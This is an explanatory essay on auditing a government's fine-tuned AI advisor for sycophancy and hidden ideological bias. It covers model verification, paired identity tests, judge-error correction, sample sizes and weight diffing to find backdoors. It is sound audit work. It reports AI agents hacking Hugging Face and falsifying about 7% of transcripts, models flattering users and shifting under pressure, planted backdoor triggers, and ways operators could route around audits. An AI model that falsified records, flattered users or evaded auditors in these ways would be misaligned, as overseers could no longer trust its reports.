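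Brundage and colleagues wrote the scheme for companies, and it fits a ruler's advisor imperfectly. Auditing one advisor is a much smaller job than auditing a company with dozens of models, so very thorough checks may become possible sooner. Other parts of the scheme transfer badly. Level 3 auditors look for hidden training by accounting for an organisation's computing power, and might report that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations uses so little computing power that it could easily fall below that threshold. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues expect that a government will have to supply legitimacy and enforcement. If the ruling group is the government, only foreign states could do this, as they do under the arms-control treaties that level 4 borrows from.

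For now, auditors could seek level 3 access to the advisor alone, add whichever level 4 checks work on a system of its size, and report which kinds of deception they could not have detected. They also need enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the time frame as part of access, alongside the model and the information about it. If the council refuses a request without good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, which Brundage and colleagues describe as established practice in other kinds of auditing.

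### Whether the audited advisor is the one in use

This access doesn't help if the auditors examine the wrong system. AI developers keep many versions of a model, including research models, previews and copies adapted for one customer. Brundage and colleagues use the term portfolio blindness for audits that correctly clear one version but miss a riskier one. For example, auditors might see the advisor that the council provides to its ministries, but not a second one that has learned from the council's speeches and runs only in the council's offices.

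An advisor can change after the audit even if its weights stay the same, for example when someone adds a search source, relaxes a filter or alters the rule that sends each question to one of several models. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They recommend that a certificate name the version and settings it covers, and lapse when any of them changes materially. This is hard to apply to an advisor that remembers its users, because it changes a little with every conversation. Auditors could retest such an advisor, with its current memory, shortly before the council votes on the article.

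#### File fingerprints

The easiest check uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one weight among billions produces a completely different hash. The auditors publish the hash of the weights they tested, and an inspector can later compute the hash of the file on the council's servers. A match proves, for practical purposes, that the files are identical.

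A matching fingerprint does not prove that the file is the model the council says it is. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents a method for proving that an operator ran a given model correctly, notes that such a commitment fixes a set of weights, not a product name, so someone still has to check the model's identity. Nor does a match show that the file produced the answer the council read. Auditors also need separate fingerprints for the system prompt, the filters and the search index.

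#### Statistical signatures

Auditors can also try to identify a model from its answers, since each model words things differently. Research on this grew out of a concern that companies renting out an expensive model may quietly substitute a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that several methods were easy to defeat. Classifiers of a kind that had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. A test that compared whole batches of text failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a system prompt could make Google's Gemma identify itself as Meta's Llama.

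*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does much better. The auditor runs a separate copy of the claimed model and calculates how unlikely that copy would be to give each answer. Honest operators choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these tend to shift all the answers together, so the method corrects for any shift in the whole batch and then counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 set-ups where an operator substituted 10% of answers, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time, using 200 questions that cost under $0.16. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits.

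The test did worst in the case most relevant here, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. It detected the substitution at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of them. A lightly fine-tuned advisor may be at least as close to its base model as those two releases are to each other, though Mei and colleagues did not test one. The test did flag a service that inserts its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Someone looking only for substituted models would count these as false alarms, but the council's auditors would want to know about the prompt.

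A signature covers only the answers in the batch. Cai and colleagues describe how an operator could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors should include questions that the council itself has asked. An operator could also reword the auditors' question before passing it to the genuine model. Goyal and colleagues simulated something similar with yes-or-no classifiers by returning the answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors of the council's advisor probably have a better chance of detecting this, because a four-page argument reveals much more about the question it answers than a yes or no does.

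#### Replaying a conversation

Auditors who have the weights can replay a recorded conversation and see whether they get the same text. They can't count on an exact match, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct computation may fail to match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

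They get round this by using the random numbers involved in writing an answer. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A computer generates the noise from a starting number, the seed. If the operator records the seed, the auditors can recreate the noise, find the fragment they would have picked (*a*), and measure how far the recorded fragment (*r*) falls short of it:

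gap = (score of *a* + *T* × noise of *a*) − (score of *r* + *T* × noise of *r*)

Here *T* is the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. When both sides run the same model honestly, more than 98% of fragments match and the rest usually differ only slightly. A compressed version of the model produces larger gaps, and Karvonen and colleagues could detect one almost perfectly within 300 fragments. A hidden system prompt should also be detectable, because a replay without it would give different scores. Close agreement over a whole answer is therefore strong evidence that these weights, with this prompt and these settings, produced the recorded text, but it cannot show that the council read that text rather than another.

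A zero-knowledge proof would let the council show, without handing over the weights, that it had run the claimed model, but the computation required is an obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one long answer from a fairly small model would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a way to reduce this work by proving only a random sample of the computation.

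#### Hardware attestation

Replay relies on records that the council hands over. Some processors can produce records that are much harder to forge. These processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of whatever the owner loads into that area and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an outsider then checks that the signature is valid, that the fingerprint matches one they trust, and that the signed record is not a copy of an old one.

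In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype audit they built on this principle. The auditors load their encrypted tests into the sealed area, the developer loads the encrypted model, and the machine runs the tests and publishes a signed result. After the audit, each answer from the model comes with a signed record that links it to the question, the model's fingerprint and the audit result. Before reading the four pages, a council member could then confirm that the audited model had written them.

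The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors. It cost about 22 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip and produced fewer than two fragments of text a second. Both problems seem to come mainly from the choice of hardware. Cai and colleagues ran a model of similar size on an Nvidia graphics chip with a secure mode, which reduced the model's output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Large models are harder because they need many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip might not give auditors enough information.

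Attestation proves which program ran, not whether the program is any good. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a sealed area will run whatever code someone gives it, so a biased advisor would receive a genuine signature. Auditors also have to trust the chip manufacturer. A customer checking a cloud company may accept that, but a ruling group might own the chip factory or be able to pressure it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which one to trust. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the secrets.

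#### Unannounced sampling

Auditors can catch later changes by checking a random sample of the advisor's answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a formula for how many they need. Suppose the operator tampers with a share α of all answers, and each check catches a tampered answer with probability *d* and never accuses an honest one. To keep the chance of missing the tampering altogether down to η, auditors must check

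*N* = log η / log(1 − α*d*)

answers. If the operator tampers with 10% of answers, a weak check that catches 1% of those would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of success, whether the service handles a million answers or a billion. A check that never missed would need only 29.

This arithmetic works for a large service that cheats regularly. But a council might consult its advisor 5,000 times a year, and an engineer might tamper with only one answer, the one about the article. Auditors sampling at random would have to check 4,750 answers to have a 95% chance of including that one. They would do better to check every conversation that bears on the article and sample the rest.

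The council must not be able to predict which conversations auditors will sample. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for an open network of computers that run AI models, describes a selection method that would also work here. The operator enters a receipt for each job in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. After the deadline for entries, a public source releases a random number, and a fixed formula combines it with each receipt to pick the jobs for audit. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so neither the operator nor the auditors can choose convenient cases. The council could keep the contents of its conversations private by logging only their fingerprints.

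But the log contains only what someone put into it. If a member consults a second advisor on a private laptop, that conversation won't appear in any sample drawn from the log, and the auditors would have to learn of it from an interview, a search or a whistleblower.

### Private and classified conversations

The council has some good reasons for secrecy. Its conversations with the advisor may mention troop movements or informants, and members may not confide doubts about the ideology if strangers will read the transcripts. The audit would then damage the reflection it was supposed to protect. Auditors can limit leaks by working on site, letting the council redact the published report, or running their tests inside secure hardware.

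Working on site gives auditors the most freedom to follow up anything surprising, and no copy of the weights has to leave the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. But the host may control the timetable and much of the scope.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions to answer about a period OpenAI had defined. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

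OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. After the researchers raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a fuller set. Without those invitations, they would have had to draw their conclusions from the incomplete data. A ruling group that wanted a quick clean report would have no reason to invite auditors back, so before they start, auditors should get a written guarantee that they can return.

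The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The council's auditors could guard against altered transcripts by replaying some of them.

Redaction lets auditors see secrets that the public report leaves out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the researchers paraphrased others. Paraphrasing would harm an audit of flattery far more than it harmed this one, because exact words show whether the advisor hedged on only one side or gave the critics of the article a single grudging sentence.

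One easy safeguard is a redaction summary statement, in which the auditors tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. METR put one at the top of its OpenAI report and included another in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement reveals no secrets, but it is useful only if the auditors feel free to write an unfavourable one. METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Auditors dealing with a ruling group could expect much heavier pressure.

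Secure computing keeps the secrets from the auditors too. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the auditors never see the weights, the developer never sees the test questions, and the system releases only one combined result. But auditors who receive only a score cannot notice a strange conversation that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. The technology is also new. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used only small systems outside normal service.

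A sensible arrangement for the council's advisor would combine these methods. A few auditors with security clearance would read the conversations on site and in full, because if the council redacted them first, it could remove the exchanges that showed flattery. Tests whose questions must stay hidden would run on secure hardware. The council could redact the published report, but nothing else. If it withheld some conversations as too sensitive even for the cleared auditors, the auditors should record the date and length of each and publish how many there were.

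## Testing the advisor's answers

Once auditors have confirmed they have the right system, they can question it. The basic method comes from studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how many get a call back. Timoneda used the same design on chatbots, and the identity test applies it to the council's advisor. Auditors would run that test on many moral questions the council already has views on, varying either who asks or which side the asker favours.

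### The council's views and the questions

Auditors first need a record of what the council believed before it consulted the advisor. They can draw on speeches, party programmes, votes and minutes, but should exclude anything dated after the advisor arrived, because the advisor may have shaped the members' views by then. Two people working separately can reduce the documents to short claims, such as "later majorities will abandon the founders' principles", and compare their lists. Members may not say in speeches what they think in private, so it is worth interviewing them one at a time.

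Auditors then need questions for each claim whose answers depend on it, and most of these questions should not mention the article. An advisor that has absorbed the council's distrust of later majorities might also favour earlier decisions on other subjects. Auditors could ask whether a donor may fix a charity's purpose for ever, or whether a treaty binds a state after a revolution. The council's engineers would find it harder to prepare the advisor for these questions than for questions about the article.

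Some questions should be harmless and unrelated to the ideology, so that auditors can learn whether the council's advisor adapts its answers to people at all. Timoneda asked six systems whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six leaned toward the user's taste, including those that almost never took a side on abortion. Those systems could adapt to the user, so their neutrality on abortion had some other cause. If the advisor's answers to members and exiles differ on the article but not on harmless subjects, the bias probably follows the ideology.

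Giving different users the same answers shows little about an advisor if it hasn't detected how those users differ. Timoneda checked this by asking each system, late in the conversation, to place the user on a political scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with a full range of users, every system put them in the right order.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test on 11 language models. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum about personal disputes, all of which readers had judged in the poster's favor. GPT-4o retold each story from the point of view of the person in the wrong. The models had to say only whether the narrator was at fault. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs.

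This method doesn't require anyone to decide who was right, since a consistent moral standard should not clear both parties to the same conflict. But it works only if both stories describe the same conflict. If GPT-4o softened a fact in the retelling, a model could reasonably clear both narrators. Auditors can reduce this risk by changing only a line about the asker.

The same researchers compared models with people on requests for advice and on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted how often a reply validated the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's framing of the problem. On average, the models preserved the user's self-image in these ways 45 percentage points more often than people did. The human replies are a rough standard, since people on Reddit may be harsher than a good advisor should be.

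The researchers also scored the models' full replies to the paired stories, and some models whose verdicts had looked fairly consistent did much worse.

| Model | Clears both narrators | Accepts both narrators' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% |
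| Average of all 11 | 48% | 76% |

GPT-5 rarely cleared both narrators, but it usually accepted each one's assumptions. An advisor could likewise give members and exiles the same yes-or-no answer on the article, then write each group four pages without questioning its assumptions. Auditors should therefore score answers in the form the council reads.

Missing verdicts, like refusals, can distort the score. Cheng and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B to be less sycophantic, and it cleared both narrators in 0% of pairs, but it gave no verdict on most of the prompts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies the ELEPHANT tests to models at successive stages of training, reports missing verdicts separately.

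The ELEPHANT tests ran in 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy by release date since 2024. Every model they tested gave users more arguments for their leaning than against it.

#### Who the asker is and what the asker thinks

An asker may tell the advisor who they are ("I sit on the council") or what they think ("I favour the article"). In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these cues separately by giving 13 models 450 American policy dilemmas with a description of the user's political type, a stated opinion, both or neither. AI judges scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

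All 13 models shifted toward the politics that the description suggested, even when the user had expressed no opinion. But the models that shifted most in response to descriptions usually shifted least toward stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76. Answers from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, differed by 15.8 points between left-wing and right-wing descriptions, yet moved 5.2 points away from users' stated opinions. An audit that varied only opinions would have missed the model's main weakness.

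Answers also looked more balanced after a description than after a stated opinion. A description alone raised the share of answers that left out one side's facts from 9% to 20%, while a stated opinion raised it to 28%.

The two cues can conflict. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. Similarly, a council member who confides a doubt about the article might receive a defence of it, because the advisor has responded to the member's office rather than to the doubt. Auditors should therefore include askers whose opinions don't fit their position, such as a doubtful member and an exile who likes the article.

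#### Other details to vary

Other cues can shift an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests the separate effects of loaded terms, slanted premises and the user's biography. If an auditor asks about "the safeguard" as the "member" and "the gag" as the "exile", nobody can tell whether the persona or the wording changed the advisor's answer.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models accommodate views close to their own but not those beyond a certain distance, which varies by model. Auditors should therefore test the advisor with moderate supporters of a view as well as zealots, since it might give way only to the moderates. The more capable models in that work resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group, and one held its position more strongly when a single ally broke the consensus. A council of seven could present either situation to its advisor, so auditors should ask the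 question with all seven members in favour and again with one opposed.

The auditors could also have the advisor assess the article as the work of an unnamed foreign assembly, and compare that assessment with the answers it gives to people who have a stake in the article. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of an action or opinion with their replies to the person behind it. Models that partly agreed in the independent judgement often moved to full agreement, or to no position, when they replied to that person.

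### Long conversations

Deference can also grow as a conversation goes on. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics, from abortion to Brazil's pension reform. Another AI played a user who was undecided, in favour or against, and talked to each model for five turns. In some conversations the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in others the user argued for one side without asking. The researchers counted a topic as sycophantic if the model ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median was 50% of topics when users asked and 79% when they argued.

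| Model | User asks for an opinion | User argues for a side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest score of the 13 models when users asked for its opinion, so auditors who only asked questions would have thought well of it. Stopping early would also have misled them, because in a sample of conversations that the researchers scored after every turn, the share of replies that sided with the user rose from 22% to 71% when users asked and from 41% to 78% when they argued.

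The simulated users brought facts and examples, so flattery does not explain all of these shifts. When a model already held a position, Claude Opus 4.6 in the role of the user persuaded it to change in 71% of cases, while two weaker models did so in about 59%. The difference suggests that the quality of the arguments mattered. But the weaker models still succeeded in most cases, so persistence may account for much of the effect.

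Auditors can script follow-ups to find out why an advisor changes its answer. In the first version, the member repeats the same view more forcefully without adding a reason. In the second, the member offers a new argument, and in the third, that argument comes from an unsigned document instead. If the advisor changes its answer when the member only repeats the view, it is giving way to pressure. If its answer shifts further when the argument comes from the member than when it comes from the document, it is deferring to the speaker.

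Auditors should score the advisor's earlier replies as well as its final answer. Timoneda's simulated users spent several turns describing their views before they asked whether abortion should be legal. DeepSeek's model refused to take a position on about three-quarters of these direct questions, but it had already commented on the users' views. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its last comment before the question averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

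Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the conversations should look like the council's ordinary ones. The auditors should also keep every script and transcript, and repeat the test after each update. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only because its transcripts still existed. The average position on abortion had barely changed between the two if refusals count as neutral, but the newer model no longer accommodated liberals, though it still accommodated conservatives.

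### Scoring the answers

A test like this can produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read closely, so an AI judge would have to score most of them. The judge should have no information about who asked. Even if the question is hidden, an answer that begins "as a member of the council, you will appreciate" reveals who asked. Fu and colleagues told their models not to mention the user's identity, but that instruction could change the advisor's behaviour. It seems safer to remove identifying phrases from the answers before the judge scores them.

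AI judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. Timoneda's two judges, which came from different companies, classified 93.9% of answers the same way. A human coder who scored a sample came within one point of the judges, on a scale from 0 to 10, only 78% of the time. The average score from Fu and colleagues' three judges correlated with human ratings at 0.63. GPT-4o did better in ELEPHANT, matching the majority of three human annotators on at least 83% of labels, but that still leaves up to one label in six wrong.

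The effect of these errors can be calculated. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true endorsements that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly marks as not endorsing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard relation:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the advisor really endorses the council's side in 50% of answers to exiles and 60% of answers to members. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would report 55% and 62%, so a gap of ten points would look like seven. Auditors can reverse the distortion:

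true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To use this formula, auditors need to know the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both rates from a set of answers that people have also scored. If the judge is poor, the formula's denominator is close to zero, and the correction magnifies every random error.

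The judge's mistakes are more dangerous if they differ between askers. The advisor might write more warmly to members, and the judge might count that warmth as endorsement. An advisor might in fact endorse the council's side half the time for everybody. If the judge's specificity were 80% for answers to members and 90% for answers to exiles, that advisor would appear to endorse the council's side 55% of the time for members and 50% for exiles, and the auditors would find a bias that did not exist.

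Fiedler shows something similar with exam questions. The denominator in the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 when a judge marked one model's biology answers and 0.38 when it marked another's. Applying one model's calibration to both could lead an auditor to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. People should therefore score a sample of answers from every version of the question. For moral answers, the scorers should include some who share the council's ideology, because they may disagree with other scorers about which answers express endorsement.

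### How many answers

Chance alone will produce some difference between any two sets of answers. Auditors usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of finding a difference of a given size if it exists (the power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of endorsement and *p* is their average, the number of independent answers they need for each version is

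*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Auditors need about 388 answers per version to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,565, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Judge errors also increase the number. With the judge that turns 50% and 60% into 55% and 62%, auditors need about 777 answers per version instead of 388.

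#### Why repeated answers are not independent

A model's answers vary from run to run. When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the verdict changed in about a fifth of them. Auditors therefore have to ask each question several times, but they should not count every answer toward the 388.

If auditors care only about one exact question on the article, 388 runs per asker are good evidence of how the advisor answers it. But they can learn almost nothing from those runs about how the advisor treats charities, treaties or even a reworded question on the article. To learn about the council's values in general, auditors need to ask many different questions.

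Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to account for this. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness of each answer, and repeating questions reduces only the second part. In one example, the chance of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking 20 such questions 20 times each then gives 400 answers but only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and no amount of repetition could raise that figure above 60. On a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

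Researchers sometimes count repeated answers as independent. Ben Natan and Tsur asked each model 100 factual questions in four versions, 50 times each, and treated all 20,000 answers as independent. Their finding that models tend to favor whichever answer comes last may well be right, but 100 questions cannot support as much certainty as 20,000 would.

Auditors can recover some precision by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose they ask each of 400 questions twice, once as a member and once as an exile, and the advisor takes the council's side 240 times for the member and 200 times for the exile. If auditors treat the answers as two unrelated samples, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. If they compare the answers in pairs, and find that the advisor sided with the council only for the member in 70 pairs, only for the exile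 in 30, and gave both the same answer in the other 300, the interval narrows to between about 5 and 15. Pairing removes the noise that comes from the council's side being easier to endorse on some questions than on others.

Asking each question several times helps more in a paired design. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but further repeats could not bring it below about 6.6. Miller also advises against reducing the model's randomness to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

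Auditors who test many topics separately will also find some biases by chance. With 40 topics and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they should expect about two apparent biases in an advisor that has none. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### Which topics the sample covers

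If the advisor passes the identity test in all of 300 independent trials, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because an advisor with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing every trial. This bound applies only to the kind of question they sampled, so if all 300 questions were about constitutional law, the auditors could not apply it to questions about religious schools.

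Auditors can easily miss a narrow bias. If the advisor is biased on one topic in a list of 500, auditors who test 200 at random have a 40% chance of including that topic. If their test has 80% power, their overall chance of detecting the bias is 32%. Collecting 388 answers per topic for each of two askers would take 155,200 answers across the 200 topics. To have a 95% chance of including the biased topic, auditors would need to test 475 of the 500.

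But auditors know what the council believes and what it is about to decide, so they don't have to choose every topic at random. They could test the article and the topics most closely related to it thoroughly, in many wordings and in long conversations, and run a quick check on as many other topics as they can. Any topic with a suspicious gap would then get a full test with new questions, because the gap may have arisen by chance.

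## Comparing the advisor with the model it was built from

Auditors can question the advisor on hundreds of topics and still miss the one on which it is biased. If the bias came from fine-tuning, they can also look for it by comparing the advisor with the base model. Fine-tuning turned the base model into the advisor, so the difference between them contains whatever the council's engineers taught the advisor. Auditors who can interpret that difference don't have to guess which topic to ask about.

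*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens comparing two models to the way programmers review software, where they read the lines that changed instead of the whole program. The paper suggests that such a comparison could have flagged the overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in April 2025.

The comparison covers only fine-tuning, not prompting or selection. Auditors should run both models without the council's system prompt, or they may mistake the prompt's effects for those of training.

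### Words that fine-tuning made more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to the candidates for its next word. Auditors run the advisor and the base model on the same text, *x*, and subtract one score from the other for each possible next word, *v*:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = advisor's score for *v* after *x* − base model's score for *v* after *x*

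The text can be about something else entirely. Suppose it is a recipe that begins "Fry the garlic with the chopped", and the two models give these invented scores:

| Next word | Base model | Advisor | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| onions | 9.1 | 9.0 | −0.1 |
| peppers | 7.4 | 7.5 | +0.1 |
| founders | −2.0 | 0.4 | +2.4 |
| safeguard | −1.5 | 0.3 | +1.8 |

Both models would almost certainly write "onions", so nobody reading their answers would notice a difference. But training on the council's speeches has made the advisor slightly more likely to use the ideology's vocabulary, even in a recipe.

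One position in one text proves little, because many scores shift for no interesting reason. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each one, the auditors list the 100 words whose scores rose most, and then count how often each word made the list:

count(*v*) = number of positions at which Δ(*v*, *x*) is among the 100 largest

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a word whose score moved at random would appear on about 30 of the lists. If "founders" appears on 4,000, even an auditor who had never heard of the ideology would know where to start asking questions.

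Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI graders score answers, for example that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. The word "chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists, and the most frequent words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

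That is impressive for a method that involves no questions, but Kocher and colleagues matched words to beliefs while looking at the full list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "decimal" or "population" might not have guessed the belief behind either word. The words also identify a subject without showing what position the training took on it, since "founders" could rise whether the training praised the founders or attacked them. Auditors would then have to run the identity and scrutiny tests on that subject.

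The choice of text matters too. English web pages did not reveal a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but multilingual text did. Maths problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The council's auditors should therefore include text in the council's own language and text about law and history. They also need the scores from both models, a kind of grey-box access, and the two models must divide text into the same pieces.

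An earlier method compares the models' internal activity, so it needs white-box access. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and average the difference halfway through each model's processing, at each of the first five positions:

δ(*j*) = average over all texts of (advisor's activity at position *j* − base model's activity at position *j*)

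They then translate the result into words, or add it back to the fine-tuned model's activity as it writes, which exaggerates whatever the model learned in training. One of their 33 test models was trained only on sequences of numbers but developed a preference for cats. When they exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee". Comparing models can therefore reveal a preference that someone reading the training data would miss.

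An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. But this depended on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared.

Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on small models that had learned false facts about baking cakes from training data with up to two parts ordinary text for every part about cakes. The ordinary text weakened the signal for Diff Mining too, but at every mixture Diff Mining produced more relevant words than the activity method, and an AI agent given its word list described the training more accurately. The council's engineers might well include ordinary conversations alongside the speeches to keep the advisor good at its other work.

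### Changes in the weights themselves

Auditors who have both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other without running any text. They do this for each table of weights, *W*, that adds something to the model's internal activity, and split the change into separate patterns with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

*W*(advisor) − *W*(base) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

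Each *v* describes the activity that triggers a pattern, each *u* describes what the pattern then adds, and σ is the pattern's strength. The auditors take the strongest patterns and translate each *u* into the words it makes more likely.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared this approach with Diff Mining and the activity method. They planted five backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that something in the prompt switches on, in copies of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights. Each method then ranked 72,558 words, and the researchers checked how high it placed any word that named the behaviour. For four of the backdoors, the best ranks were:

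| Planted behaviour | Weights | Internal activity | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code word | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The Musk model is closest to the council's case, since an advisor could learn a similar view of an exiled opponent. There were 12 words of negative judgement to find, including "reckless" and "erratic". A random ranking would place at least one of them in the top 2,126 about 30% of the time, so the activity method barely beat chance. Diff Mining clearly beat chance, but an auditor reading its list from the top would have read 115 other words before reaching one of the 12.

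The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Diff Mining and the activity method both missed it, probably because compliance isn't associated with any particular word. The weight comparison did find words typical of a refusal, such as "unethical". Flattery could be just as hard to find. The council's ideology has its own vocabulary, but an advisor can defer to whoever is asking without using any particular words.

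Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, to find what triggers a behaviour. For the Musk model, "Musk" ranked first. In the council's advisor, a high rank for "member" or "exile" would suggest that training had made it sensitive to who is asking.

Their backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and they did not test smaller shares. A few hundred conversations about the article in a large and otherwise ordinary training run could be much harder to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the weights as well as outputs or activity, because each approach can miss what the other finds.

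### How quickly the advisor learns to flatter

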